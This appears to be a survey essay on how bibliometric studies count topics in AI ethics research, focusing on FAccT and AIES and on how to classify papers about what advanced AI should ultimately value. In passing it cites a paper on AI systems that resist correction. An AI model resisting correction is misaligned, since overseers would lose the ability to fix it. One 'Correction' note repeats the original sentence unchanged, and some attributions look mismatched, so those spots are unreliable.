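# Counting What Academic AI Ethics Studies: Bibliometric Evidence on Fairness, Governance and the Values of Advanced AI

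## What these studies count and why

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. The field's two main conferences both began in February 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). ACM and AAAI are professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Several groups of researchers have since counted the papers from these conferences by topic. Others have counted journal articles, or the principles in the AI ethics guidelines that companies and governments publish.

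The counts bear on whether academic AI ethics studies what advanced AI should ultimately value, or mainly whether existing systems are fair and who governs them. Researchers who study the values of advanced AI might ask whether an AI far more capable than people should serve their present wishes, their welfare, or the welfare of every being that can suffer. Those who study fairness and governance might ask whether a bank's credit model turns down more applicants from one ethnic group, and who should be held accountable for it. Both are ethical questions about AI, so readers can't tell from the field's name how its researchers divide their time between them.

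### Two conferences with different scopes

FAccT grew out of a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The series began in 2014 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference (Dudy, Simson and Long, *Taking Stock at FAccT*, 2026). The first full conference, at New York University's law school, had 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials, and the organizers expected more than 450 people to attend. The conference was first called FAT*, joined ACM in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. The two prizewinning papers of 2018 illustrate its early interests. One measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when its designers make it fairer, and the other was a case study of risk prediction at a Pennsylvania county's child protection hotline.

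FAccT draws on computer science, law, the social sciences and the humanities. Its standing description covers systems that affect access to credit, insurance, healthcare, parole and immigration, and the question of whether people should hand such decisions to computers at all. Its organizers call this breadth a "big tent," but the strategic plan that FAccT (2019) adopted limits the conference to problems that are "realistic over the near-term" and excludes "purely hypothetical" ones. FAccT still listed that plan as one of its two guiding documents in July 2026, and the organizers repeated the exclusion in the calls for papers for the 2026 and 2027 meetings.

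This matters a good deal for anyone who counts FAccT papers. A reviewer could reasonably turn away an essay on what a superintelligent system should value, on the ground that no such system exists yet. If few such essays appear in the proceedings, the admission rule may explain part of the shortage, and researchers' lack of interest only the rest. The rule does leave room for judgment. In the 2027 call, FAccT also welcomes moral and political philosophy, studies of future technologies, and "value alignment and human feedback." (Value alignment means making an AI system act on intended human values or preferences. The phrase also covers the question of whose values those should be.)

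AIES had a wider scope from the start. *New Conference* (2017), the announcement from ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), invited papers on value alignment, "human-level AI" and "controlling AI" alongside fairness, jobs and law. The first meeting, in New Orleans, opened with a public panel on the arrival and consequences of superhuman intelligence. According to *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018), the sponsors included IBM Research, DeepMind's ethics unit and two nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risks, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute.

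The conference has grown roughly fourfold, from 61 accepted papers in 2018 to 238 in 2025, according to a table in its program (AIES, 2025). Its program chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy, and the papers are just as mixed. *Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2025) includes a method for adapting a language model to the differing values of its users, an audit of audio datasets, and a study of worker protests at Google and Microsoft. The call for papers for the ninth meeting, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2026), still lists value alignment and the control of AI systems but no longer lists "human-level AI", and the organizers now especially encourage work on real deployments. They describe the list as illustrative, so the change is only a weak sign of where the conference is heading.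 Still, a paper about the values of future AI is easier to place at AIES than at FAccT, and a study that pools the two conferences hides that difference.

### AI safety and the guidelines

AI safety is the study of how AI systems, especially very capable ones, might fail, be misused or escape human control, and how to prevent this. It is the field that commentators most often contrast with AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle between the two fields over scarce resources, including public attention and funding.

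The research only partly divides into AI ethics work on the fairness of current systems and AI safety work on the values of future ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics focuses on injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety focuses on future risks from growing capabilities. But they also found that much of AI safety was technical work on matters such as robustness and adversarial attacks, and that methods for learning human values appeared in both fields. A researcher who protects an image classifier against doctored inputs works on AI safety without taking any view of what AI should value. The size of the AI safety literature is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers study ultimate values.

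AI ethics guidelines are another genre. Companies, governments and professional bodies write them to set out principles, such as transparency or privacy, that AI developers should respect. Guidelines show which principles an institution was willing to endorse in public, perhaps in a single sentence, whereas a conference paper takes months of work and has to be accepted by reviewers. Even if every guideline mentioned fairness, we could infer very little from that about how many researchers study it.

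### The same ten papers, counted differently

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications through their words, topics, authors and citations. Counting topics is one branch of it. Another is studying who writes papers with whom, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does, on the reasoning that co-authors engage more fully with each other's research than people who only cite one another. The set of documents a study counts is its corpus.

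Suppose a corpus holds ten papers. Three deal only with fairness, two only with governance, and one only with explanation, meaning ways to make a system's decisions understandable. The other four deal with both fairness and governance. One of those might examine a law that requires employers to test their hiring software for bias.

A coder, the person who assigns papers to categories, may have to give each paper a single label. She then has to decide what each of the four mixed papers is mainly about. Suppose she files one under fairness and three under governance. Under multi-label coding, where a paper can fall under several categories, she gives each mixed paper both labels instead of choosing between them.

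| Topic | One label per paper | Several labels: share of papers | Several labels: share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Governance | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| Explanation | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

Fairness accounts for 40% or 70% of the same ten papers depending on how they are counted, and the order of the two leading topics changes too. The percentages total 140% when the four mixed papers count twice. The last column totals 100% because it divides by the fourteen labels instead of the ten papers. A reader who compared the 70% from one study with the 50% from another could easily see a decline in fairness research where only the denominator had changed.

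Papers are sometimes counted under one category and sometimes under several. FAccT (2025) explained on its blog that authors submitting to the 2026 conference had to choose a primary and a secondary focus area so that organizers could match papers with reviewers. FAccT (2026) later broke down the 325 accepted papers by primary area alone. Thirty fell under "normative foundations and implications," which includes moral and political philosophy. That figure leaves out papers whose authors chose this area as their secondary one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed each paper up to three categories of risk or remedy. This represents mixed papers better, although a very broad one could still lose its fourth topic.

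### Who counts, and for what

Most detailed counts of AI ethics research come from people in the field. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) collected 224 papers from the conference's first four years. They wanted to test a complaint within the community that a few narrow topics, such as mathematical definitions of fairness, were crowding out more pressing ones like AI governance. Their counts largely supported the complaint, with fairness and machine learning the most common topics.

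Three of the five researchers had long been involved in FAccT scholarship, and the team disclosed that it began the study convinced that the conference needed more varied topics and politics. A skeptic could fairly ask whether a team with other convictions would have drawn the categories the same way.

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "A skeptic could fairly ask whether a team with other convictions would have drawn the categories the same way."]

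A research community can also examine itself by polling its members. Dudy and colleagues had 128 participants vote on 59 statements about what FAccT is and what it should become. Such a vote shows what members want from the conference, which a count of accepted papers cannot do, but the voters chose to take part and may not be typical.

Other studies cover a single theme. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from AIES and FAccT, started from 235 papers that matched a set of keywords. Among these papers, topics related to explanations and accountability had recently grown, while those related to ethics and norms had declined in relative terms. This is suggestive evidence on the question of ultimate values, but it covers only papers that matched the keywords.

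Critics of AI safety also use bibliometric evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique that centers on anti-Blackness, draws on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including FAccT and AIES. The ethics conferences supply only 2.5% of the papers, so an overall percentage would almost entirely describe machine learning and language processing. Drawing many conclusions about the ethics papers would require counting them separately.

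Research funders can also use these figures. A small share of papers might mean that a topic has too few researchers and that another grant would achieve more there than in a crowded area. It might equally mean that the work appears in philosophy journals instead, or that the topic deserves no more attention than it gets.

### The steps of a count

A count has five steps: define the category, choose the corpus, code the documents, compute the shares and interpret them. The first AIES program is small enough to try these steps on, with value alignment as the category.

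The definition is ambiguous because a paper on teaching robots good manners and a paper on whose values an AI should follow could both qualify. The corpus is ambiguous too. It could be the 32 papers presented in the eight paper sessions or all the accepted papers, which number 61 according to the table in the 2025 program and 57 according to the welcome letter on the same page.

The organizers placed four of the 32 papers (12.5%) in a session called "value alignment." A search of the titles for the same phrase finds one paper (about 3%), Daniel Estrada's on the rights of service robots. The organizers had put that paper in the session on machine ethics, so the two methods have no papers in common.

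Interpreting the counts is even harder. One of the four papers in the value alignment session was about robots that learn social norms so they can move among people. Another, judging by its title, was about AI systems that resist correction. Neither title suggests a paper about what an advanced AI should ultimately value, but readers could not tell that from a count of "12.5% value alignment".

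## Defining the category: when is a paper about what advanced AI should value?

So far, no large count of AI ethics papers seems to have a category for work on what advanced AI should ultimately value. Published counts have only related categories that might serve as proxies, so counting these papers directly requires first defining which ones belong.

The closest existing attempt, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), covers research on value alignment. It began with four heavily cited papers on training AI with human feedback, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. It then answered thirteen questions about each paper, including two close to the subject here: does the paper hold that AI should follow human values, and does it say which humans' values it means? It found no reference to a specific group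 of people in 91% of the papers, and neither a definition nor a description of "values" in 79%.

Neither question would pick out the right papers, though. Both would include a paper on making a chatbot respect the values of its American customers, even if the paper didn't address what a far more capable AI should promote. They might also both exclude a paper arguing that such an AI should promote the welfare of every being that can suffer, including animals.

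### A working rule

Call the question of what advanced AI should in the end value or promote the ultimate-value question, as distinct from how to make a given system fair, safe or accountable. A paper belongs in the category if it meets three conditions:

1. Its claims extend to AI far more capable than people, or to AI in general, and not only to one product, use or training method.
2. Its authors ask which ends or moral principles such AI should pursue, whose interests those ends should include, or how people should settle the matter.
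3. They defend, attack or compare answers in a substantial part of the paper. A sentence in the introduction is not enough.

The last part of the second condition covers work that names no final goal, which includes some of the most relevant work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with widely different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the "true" moral principles for AI. This answers the ultimate-value question, but a rule that admitted only papers with a named goal would exclude it.

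The first condition concerns a claim's scope. It deliberately sets no threshold such as "human-level AI," because coders would have to decide which machines had crossed it, and their decisions would soon be out of date.

The category excludes methods papers that take a set of values as given and show how to learn, measure or enforce them. It also excludes surveys of what people want from AI, unless their authors argue that those wishes should govern what advanced AI does. Finally, it excludes papers on who should regulate or own AI, unless they include an argument about the AI's own aims.

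Exclusions like these can greatly change a corpus. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) collected 172 papers on value alignment, then cut them to 85 in a second round of screening. They favoured papers on implementation over those on governance or the moral status of machines, and dropped papers about a single value. This suited a review of how alignment works in practice, but a count of ultimate-value papers that started from those 85 could miss some of the best candidates, such as an essay on whether AI should maximize happiness.

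### Five subjects that look similar

The first is existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people program a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it becomes too clever for them to stop. Nobody thinks paperclips are the right goal, so a paper on preventing this outcome need not address what advanced AI should ultimately value. The same source describes a 2002 book by Hibbard, who proposed that a future superintelligence should maximize human happiness. That book would belong in the category even if it never used the word "extinction". A critic's reply that happiness isn't the only thing that matters would also belong, but a reply that the machine might just count smiling faces would not, because that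 is a point about measurement.

In a passage quoted in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Gabriel similarly distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible scheme of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, aligning it with the best scheme for a whole society or the world. He points out that an AI could be safe and still be "a long way from what is best." Papers that stop at the minimalist aim usually fail the second condition. Coders can't rely on citations to tell these two kinds of paper apart. About a quarter of the papers in McKinlay and colleagues' first round of coding cited Bostrom, though much of the work on that subject is technical. A code such as "long-term impact" wouldn't separate them either, because it would include papers on both catastrophe and values.

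Technical value alignment causes more confusion because the word "value" is in its name. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers from a language model. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. The category excludes papers on improving this procedure but includes papers on whether preferences are the right target, if their claims are broad enough to cover advanced AI.

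Gabriel's list of possible targets shows why that choice matters. An AI might follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Suppose a smoker asks an AI assistant to order cigarettes. Placing the order follows his instructions and the preferences he reveals by smoking. Refusing may serve his interests better, and also his ideal preferences if he wishes he could quit. Most alignment researchers don't deliberate over this choice. Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the papers they reviewed treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and McKinlay and colleagues found that normative research, on which values to choose, was "comparatively rarer" than technical work. Mentioning the normative side isn't enough either, because, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026)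 points out, acknowledging it gives no framework for deciding which values should guide AI.

Machine ethics is the project of getting machines to behave morally, often by building moral rules into them. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to 1987 and the idea to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Whether a machine ethics paper belongs in the category depends on the reasons its authors give. McKinlay and colleagues found many comparisons of utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, but the merits researchers listed included being "efficient to implement," and the drawbacks included computational complexity. A comparison on those grounds is about engineering. A paper belongs in the category if its authors argue, for example, that a very capable AI should respect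 rights even when violating them would produce more welfare.

Work on the moral status of AI concerns what people owe to machines. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Their main concern is how people should act toward AI, so the paper falls outside the category, although a coder could hesitate because half of the argument is about alignment. A paper arguing that advanced AI should itself promote the welfare of other AIs would be included, because that is a claim about the AI's goals.

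The hardest boundary to draw is with fairness research. Researchers who test whether a hiring tool rejects too many women are applying a value to a particular system. Some fairness papers go further into moral theory. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that a utilitarian outlook dominates AI fairness research and that researchers should move toward duty-based ethics. This is moral philosophy, but it concerns fairness measures for systems that learn from labelled examples, so it fails the first condition. It would fit easily into FAccT's focus area for "normative foundations and implications," which is one reason that area can't stand in for this category. A fairness paper would count if, for example, it examined whether a very capable AI should accept less total welfare in return for a more equal distribution.

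### Trying the rule on conference papers

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, an AIES paper, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that developers align large language models (LLMs) with the preferences of a narrow group, and that this concentrates control over knowledge in institutions that are already powerful. They propose giving communities more say and work out how to do so in two hypothetical uses, a chatbot that advises voters and characters in a video game. The rule excludes the paper because its subject is power over present-day language models and its remedies depend on the use.

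A second careful coder could object, because Peter and Devlin also argue that alignment with human values can't be universal. If that is true of today's models, it may well be true of later ones, and it is an answer to the question of whose values AI should follow. Whether the paper meets the first condition depends on how much of its argument a coder thinks would apply to later models.

*Steerable Pluralism*, also from AIES 2025, is easier to classify. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a method for matching a language model's choices to whatever values a user specifies. The model scores each possible answer on attributes such as care, loyalty and authority, and a simple formula picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's profile. One of their datasets has six moral attributes at seven levels each, which allows 117,649 different profiles. A profile low on care is as valid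 an input as one high on care. Adams, Hu and colleagues do hold that AI should adapt to individual moral outlooks, but they use this as a reason to build the method and don't defend it at length, so the paper falls outside the category.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), a FAccT 2026 paper, analysed 1,500 written survey answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Respondents disagreed about what truthfulness meant. Some wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. The paper falls outside the category because it reports what people want from chatbots and uses that evidence to criticize current training methods, not to argue for what aims advanced AI should have.

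Coders could also disagree about this paper, as much over moral philosophy as over the paper itself. The survey asked people for core principles that a language model would always try to follow, whatever the task, which is a much wider question than how a customer service bot should talk. A coder who believes that AI ought to do what people want could count the answers as direct evidence about what AI should ultimately value. Another would say that 49% of people wanting something doesn't settle whether AI should value it.

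*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, from AIES 2025, should be easy to classify. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications on flaws in the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. A keyword search might catch the paper because they note that researchers use such tests to define what is "moral or immoral," but their subject is the quality of the tests.

Two more AIES papers fall outside the category almost by title alone. One by Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, listed in AIES's *Poster Sessions* (2025), is plainly about a statistical technique, a way of measuring fairness in regression models. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, listed in an AIES session on "AI and the Relational Self," presents an empirical model of chatbot use and loneliness, according to its subtitle.

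Other titles from the same program are too ambiguous to classify on their own. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Baum and Slavkovik, could be about a mathematical difficulty in combining preferences or about whose preferences deserve weight. Yaacov's *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* could be a theory of what AI should value or a design for software that handles moral disagreement. To classify papers like these, a coder needs to read at least the abstract, and often the argument as well.

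### How often coders would disagree

Coders' agreement on similar questions has been low after accounting for chance. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On whether AI should follow human values, Smart and colleagues' coders reached an average kappa of 0.09 and gave the same answer 57% of the time. On whether a paper specified which humans' values it meant, kappa was 0.30 and the coders gave the same answer 80% of the time.

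The rubric's wording may be part of the trouble. Coders were to look for the view that following human values is "morally justified, ethically correct, and/or strategically important." A company might think it strategically important for its chatbot to please customers but have no moral view on the matter, and two coders could reasonably code this case differently. Smart and colleagues say they don't claim to have built an objective survey.

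Better wording would help, but probably not enough. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had two people independently code the values in a 10% sample of the survey answers, which averaged about 40 words, and the coders reached a kappa of 0.49. The coders seemed to have consistent but different ideas of what labels such as "helpful" covered. A research paper is much longer, which gives coders more to disagree about, and it may address the ultimate-value question in only some passages.

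Coders can at least find out where they disagree by judging each of the three conditions separately, which a single yes or no for the whole paper would hide. If most disagreements are about the first condition, as they are for Peter and Devlin's paper, the team can add examples of claims that meet it.

### The objection that the contrast is loaded

Many fairness researchers would reject this category. When they ask what a just decision is, they are asking what an AI system should value. Labeling their work "fairness" and other work "ultimate values" makes theirs sound like routine work and the other like philosophy. A low count for "ultimate values" then looks like a failing of the field, even though it results from how the coders labeled the papers.

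Research on fairness overlaps with research on what advanced AI should value. Smart and colleagues note that pluralists about value count justice, love and knowledge among the things that are good in themselves. Yi and colleagues class fairness and justice as higher-level ethical values, and treat transparency and human control as more detailed principles for applying such values. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), problems of fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems." *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Gabriel and Keeling that describes AI alignment as "the fair treatment of claims." Tang, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) organized a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, titled *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*.

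The usual reply is that the two kinds of research differ in scope. One is about a decision system in use now, and the other is about the aims of AI that could shape much of the future. Researchers could agree on how a bank's credit model should treat applicants and still disagree about whether a very capable AI should give weight to the interests of animals, or of people born a thousand years from now. They might also agree on what advanced AI should value and still not know which measure of fair lending the bank should use.

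This reply works for the credit model and the hiring tool, but it is much weaker for general-purpose language models, which people in dozens of countries use for advice on health, politics and religion. When a developer decides whose values such a model will reflect, its more capable successors may inherit that choice. McKinlay and colleagues cite the view that near-term concerns and superintelligence lie on a continuum, and papers like Peter and Devlin's fall somewhere in the middle. The reply also fails for general theories of justice. If a fairness paper defends a principle for all AI, including very capable AI, it meets the first condition, and coders should count it whatever its title.

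A difference in scope can justify having two categories, but it isn't evidence that one matters more than the other. It also doesn't justify counting every paper that mentions fairness as not about ultimate values, because Gabriel's own proposal is a search for fair principles.

### Broad and narrow counts

Readers who accept the objection might prefer a broader rule that drops the first condition and counts any paper whose authors argue, or gather evidence, about which values or whose values an AI system should follow. Here are both rules applied to the six conference papers, Gabriel's article and the paper on Kantian fairness.

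| Paper | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel, on fair principles for alignment | Yes | Yes |
| Peter and Devlin, on decentralizing alignment | No, but open to dispute | Yes |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, on what people want | No, but open to dispute | Yes |
| *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, on fairness measures | No | Yes |
| Adams and colleagues, on steering models | No | No |
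| Eriksson and colleagues, on benchmarks | No | No |
| Almajed and colleagues, on measuring fairness | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, on AI companions | No | No |
| Total | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The share quadruples even though the papers are the same. The eight papers were picked to test a rule and are not a sample of the field, so neither percentage estimates the field's share. Even under the narrow rule, a lenient coder who included both disputed papers would report three of eight, or 37.5%.

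A still broader rule could follow *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), which calls value-alignment problems "truly ubiquitous" and counts transparency and explainability among them. That view may be right as philosophy, but a category based on it would include most of what FAccT and AIES publish, so its share would be almost no guide to how much research addresses what advanced AI should value. The narrow rule, on the other hand, might find so few papers that one or two disputed cases decide the result. If coders record their answer to each condition, they can publish both counts after reading the papers once, and readers who reject the narrow rule can still use the other count.

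## Choosing the papers to count

Coders can apply a definition only to the papers in their corpus. Researchers mainly build a corpus by taking every paper from selected conferences or by searching for particular words in a bibliographic database, which indexes thousands of journals. The two methods give quite different pictures of AI ethics, and both probably miss much of the writing on what advanced AI should value.

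### Taking whole proceedings

Researchers who take whole proceedings usually choose FAccT and AIES. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) justifies this choice by describing them as the top two conferences where the community meets and publishes. Laufer and colleagues called FAccT the "central venue" for its area. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers published by July 2025.

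The main advantage is that nobody has to guess which words authors use. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring is in the corpus even if it never uses the word "ethics". The total is also clear, and anyone can check it against the published program.

But the method leaves out all journals, books and other conferences. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) also considers CHI and CSCW, two older conferences on how people use computers, because researchers discuss responsible AI there too. Conferences' admission rules, such as FAccT's exclusion of "purely hypothetical" problems, narrow the corpus further.

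Some researchers combine the two methods by searching for keywords within chosen venues, as *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* does with FAccT and AIES. Such a search misses relevant papers that were published elsewhere or don't use the keywords.

### Searching a database by keyword

A keyword search can find papers across philosophy, medicine and law, but it also collects papers that mention the search terms only in passing and misses relevant papers that use other words. Four studies published between 2021 and 2025 show how much the results depend on the search string, the exact combination of words that a record must contain. The older studies are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most research on chatbots.

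For *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Wu and colleagues searched the subscription index Web of Science in October 2020. A record had to contain "artificial intelligence" or "big data", plus at least one of fourteen other terms, including words beginning with "ethic", "moral", "crimin" and "addiction". The search found 4,375 records, the earliest from the 1970s. Software sorted the terms in these records into four main branches: AI techniques and the ethical issues they raise, technological and political implications, data privacy, and privacy in healthcare. Two of the four branches were about privacy, even though Zhang and colleagues had left "privacy" out of the search because it would have brought in many technical papers on cybersecurity.

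*A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2022) searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a free database that Microsoft has since closed, for "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" and found 1,585 papers from 1952 to July 2021. The top keywords included "robotics," "robot" and "curriculum." The most cited paper had appeared in *Annals of Surgery*, and the most prolific author was Oussama Khatib, known for his work on robot control. The study concludes that most research on AI and ethics takes place in engineering, but it probably found this at least in part because the search retrieved many engineering papers that have little to do with ethics.

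Gao, Haverly and colleagues (2024), in *AI Ethics*, searched Scopus, another subscription index, for ten phrases such as "AI ethics," "information ethics," "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agent." They found 2,517 records from 2004 to July 2023 and kept 2,457. They dropped the other 60 because details of the author or source were missing, not because they were off topic. A second, narrower search gave them 759 articles, whose keywords they used to divide the field's history into three phases:

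- Until 2013, in what they call the incubation phase, discussion was scattered across fields such as machine ethics and computer ethics. Keywords in 2004 included "personhood" and "friendly AI."
- From 2014 to 2019, researchers wanted to give AI the virtues of an ethical person, with keywords such as "fairness," "trust" and "accountability."
- From 2020, they concentrated on preventing harm to people, with keywords such as "bias," "discrimination" and "opacity."

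The boundary between the last two phases is less sharp than it looks, because papers on the same subject, unfair treatment, could carry the keyword "fairness" in 2018 and "bias" in 2021.

Gao and colleagues also list seven key issues. One is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. Another is AI's status, which covers whether machines can be moral agents and who is responsible for what they do. The others are transparency; privacy; justice and fairness; rule by algorithm and the weakening of human abilities; and superintelligence.

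Gao and colleagues did not count the papers on each of their seven issues, so including AI's status and superintelligence in the list doesn't show what share of the field studies them. They chose the issues from highly cited papers, favored "directional and strategic topics," and concede that the selection was "not entirely scientific." Their discussion of superintelligence is mostly about catastrophic risk and whether to build such a system at all, which leaves open what it should value.

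The largest of the four is Qiu, Cheng and Huang's *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2025). They searched Web of Science for records from 2015 to 2025 with words beginning "artificial intelligen" and "ethic" in the title, abstract or keywords. Limiting the results to journal articles in English left 6,084. The main themes were algorithmic fairness, privacy, self-driving vehicles, medicine, education and generative AI. Their account of growth is less reliable, because they report 84 publications in 2021 and a peak in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 6,084.

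Such searches are still common. *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2026) drew on Web of Science and Scopus for 2020 to 2025.

| Study | Database and end of search | Search terms | Records | Prominent topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Web of Science, 2020 | AI or big data, plus any of 14 terms | 4,375 | Data privacy, health data, fairness, crime |
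| *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis* | Microsoft Academic Graph, 2021 | AI and ethics | 1,585 | Robotics, curriculum |
| Gao and colleagues | Scopus, 2023 | Any of 10 phrases | 2,457 | Fairness, trust, bias (from a subset search) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Web of Science, 2025 | AI and ethics, journal articles only | 6,084 | Fairness, medicine, education, generative AI |

### Why the lists of topics differ

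Some of the differences reflect real changes. For example, generative AI could hardly have been a leading theme in 2020. Many other differences result from the search strings.

Zhang and colleagues searched for the stems "crimin" and "liabilit", and one of the seven communities in their map of the field's evolution is about criminals. Twelve of their records came from the *Russian Journal of Criminology*. They also accepted "big data" in place of "artificial intelligence", which helps explain why health records and personal data are prominent. Gao and colleagues searched for phrases from philosophy and computer ethics, so they would miss a medical paper that discussed consent without using any of them.

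The search by Qiu and colleagues needed only two common words, so it could match papers that weren't about AI ethics. The journal with the second-highest number of articles, 98, was *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. It publishes many plans for future studies, whose abstracts have a standard heading, "Ethics and dissemination." A plan to test an AI tool for reading scans could therefore match the search because it mentions approval by an ethics committee. Such plans probably account for a good part of the 98.

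Database searches also miss much of what FAccT and AIES publish. Zhang and colleagues found 18 papers from the 2018 AIES meeting, which accepted about 60, and FAccT wasn't among their 24 most productive sources. The index may have lacked some of the missing papers, and others may not have matched the search terms because they used "machine learning" or "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". Qiu and colleagues excluded most conference papers by limiting their search to journal articles, since Web of Science classes papers in proceedings separately.

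Two studies of "AI ethics" can therefore have very few papers in common if one takes its papers from FAccT and the other from Web of Science.

### How well two conferences represent a field

Acuna and Liang (2021), in *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 from ten leading computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. They concluded that the ethics conferences cover topics that the other conferences do not. The comparison did not include philosophy or law journals, so it doesn't show that those journals neglect the same topics.

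Authors at the ethics conferences came from a wider range of fields, but most were still computer scientists. Acuna and Liang classified each author by the field in which he or she had published most often over ten years. For 70% of authors at FAccT and AIES, that field was computer science or AI, compared with 88% at the other conferences. Medicine, economics, psychology and sociology each accounted for about 1%. Philosophy was not among the ten most common fields.

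The ethics conferences were also less international. American institutions accounted for 74% of their authors, compared with 42% at the computer science conferences. China's share was 19% at the computer science conferences, but only eight authorships at FAccT and AIES over three years had a Chinese affiliation. Acuna and Liang also estimated gender and race from authors' names, an error-prone method. By that estimate, authors at the ethics conferences were less often male (68% compared with 79%) and more often white (52% compared with 37%).

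A quarter of the people who published at FAccT or AIES also published at the computer science conferences, while fewer than 1% of computer science authors published at either ethics conference. Citations from computer science papers to ethics papers seemed to be increasing, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Citations from ethics papers to computer science papers showed no clear trend.

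These figures support treating FAccT and AIES as a distinct research community, but give much less support for treating them as the whole of AI ethics, especially on topics that philosophers are likely to write about. The data end in 2020, and both conferences have grown a great deal since, so the mix of authors may have changed.

### Where work on ultimate values appears instead

Philosophers' surveys of AI ethics regularly cover the far future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* includes superintelligence and existential risk as one of its ten main debates, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has a section on "Singularity and Value Alignment." Books cover it too. Symons (2025), in *Review Essay*, describes a 2020 volume edited by the philosopher S. Matthew Liao that devotes one of its four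 groups of essays to the long-term impact of superintelligence. A corpus of conference papers would leave out all seventeen essays in that volume.

Journals hold some of the clearest examples of work on what advanced AI should ultimately value. One article, listed in the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, discusses "coherent extrapolated volition," the proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The article argues for a version that also takes account of animals and possible digital minds.

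A keyword search could still miss the article. The opening of its abstract uses the terms "AI alignment problem" and "artificial superintelligence" but contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor any word beginning with "ethic." Qiu and colleagues' search would have found the article only if those words appeared later in the abstract, in the title or among the keywords. Zhang and colleagues' search would have matched "morally," which does appear, but it also required "artificial intelligence" or "big data." Gao and colleagues' search required a set phrase such as "machine ethics."

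There seems to be no count of where papers on ultimate values appear, but there is one for a related subject. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) reviews the literature on whether people owe anything to robots and other artificial beings. The items it covers came from 105 journals, only four of which had published more than five of them. *Ethics and Information Technology* published the largest share, at 9%. Books and book chapters made up 15%, and 12% had not appeared in any journal, magazine or book.

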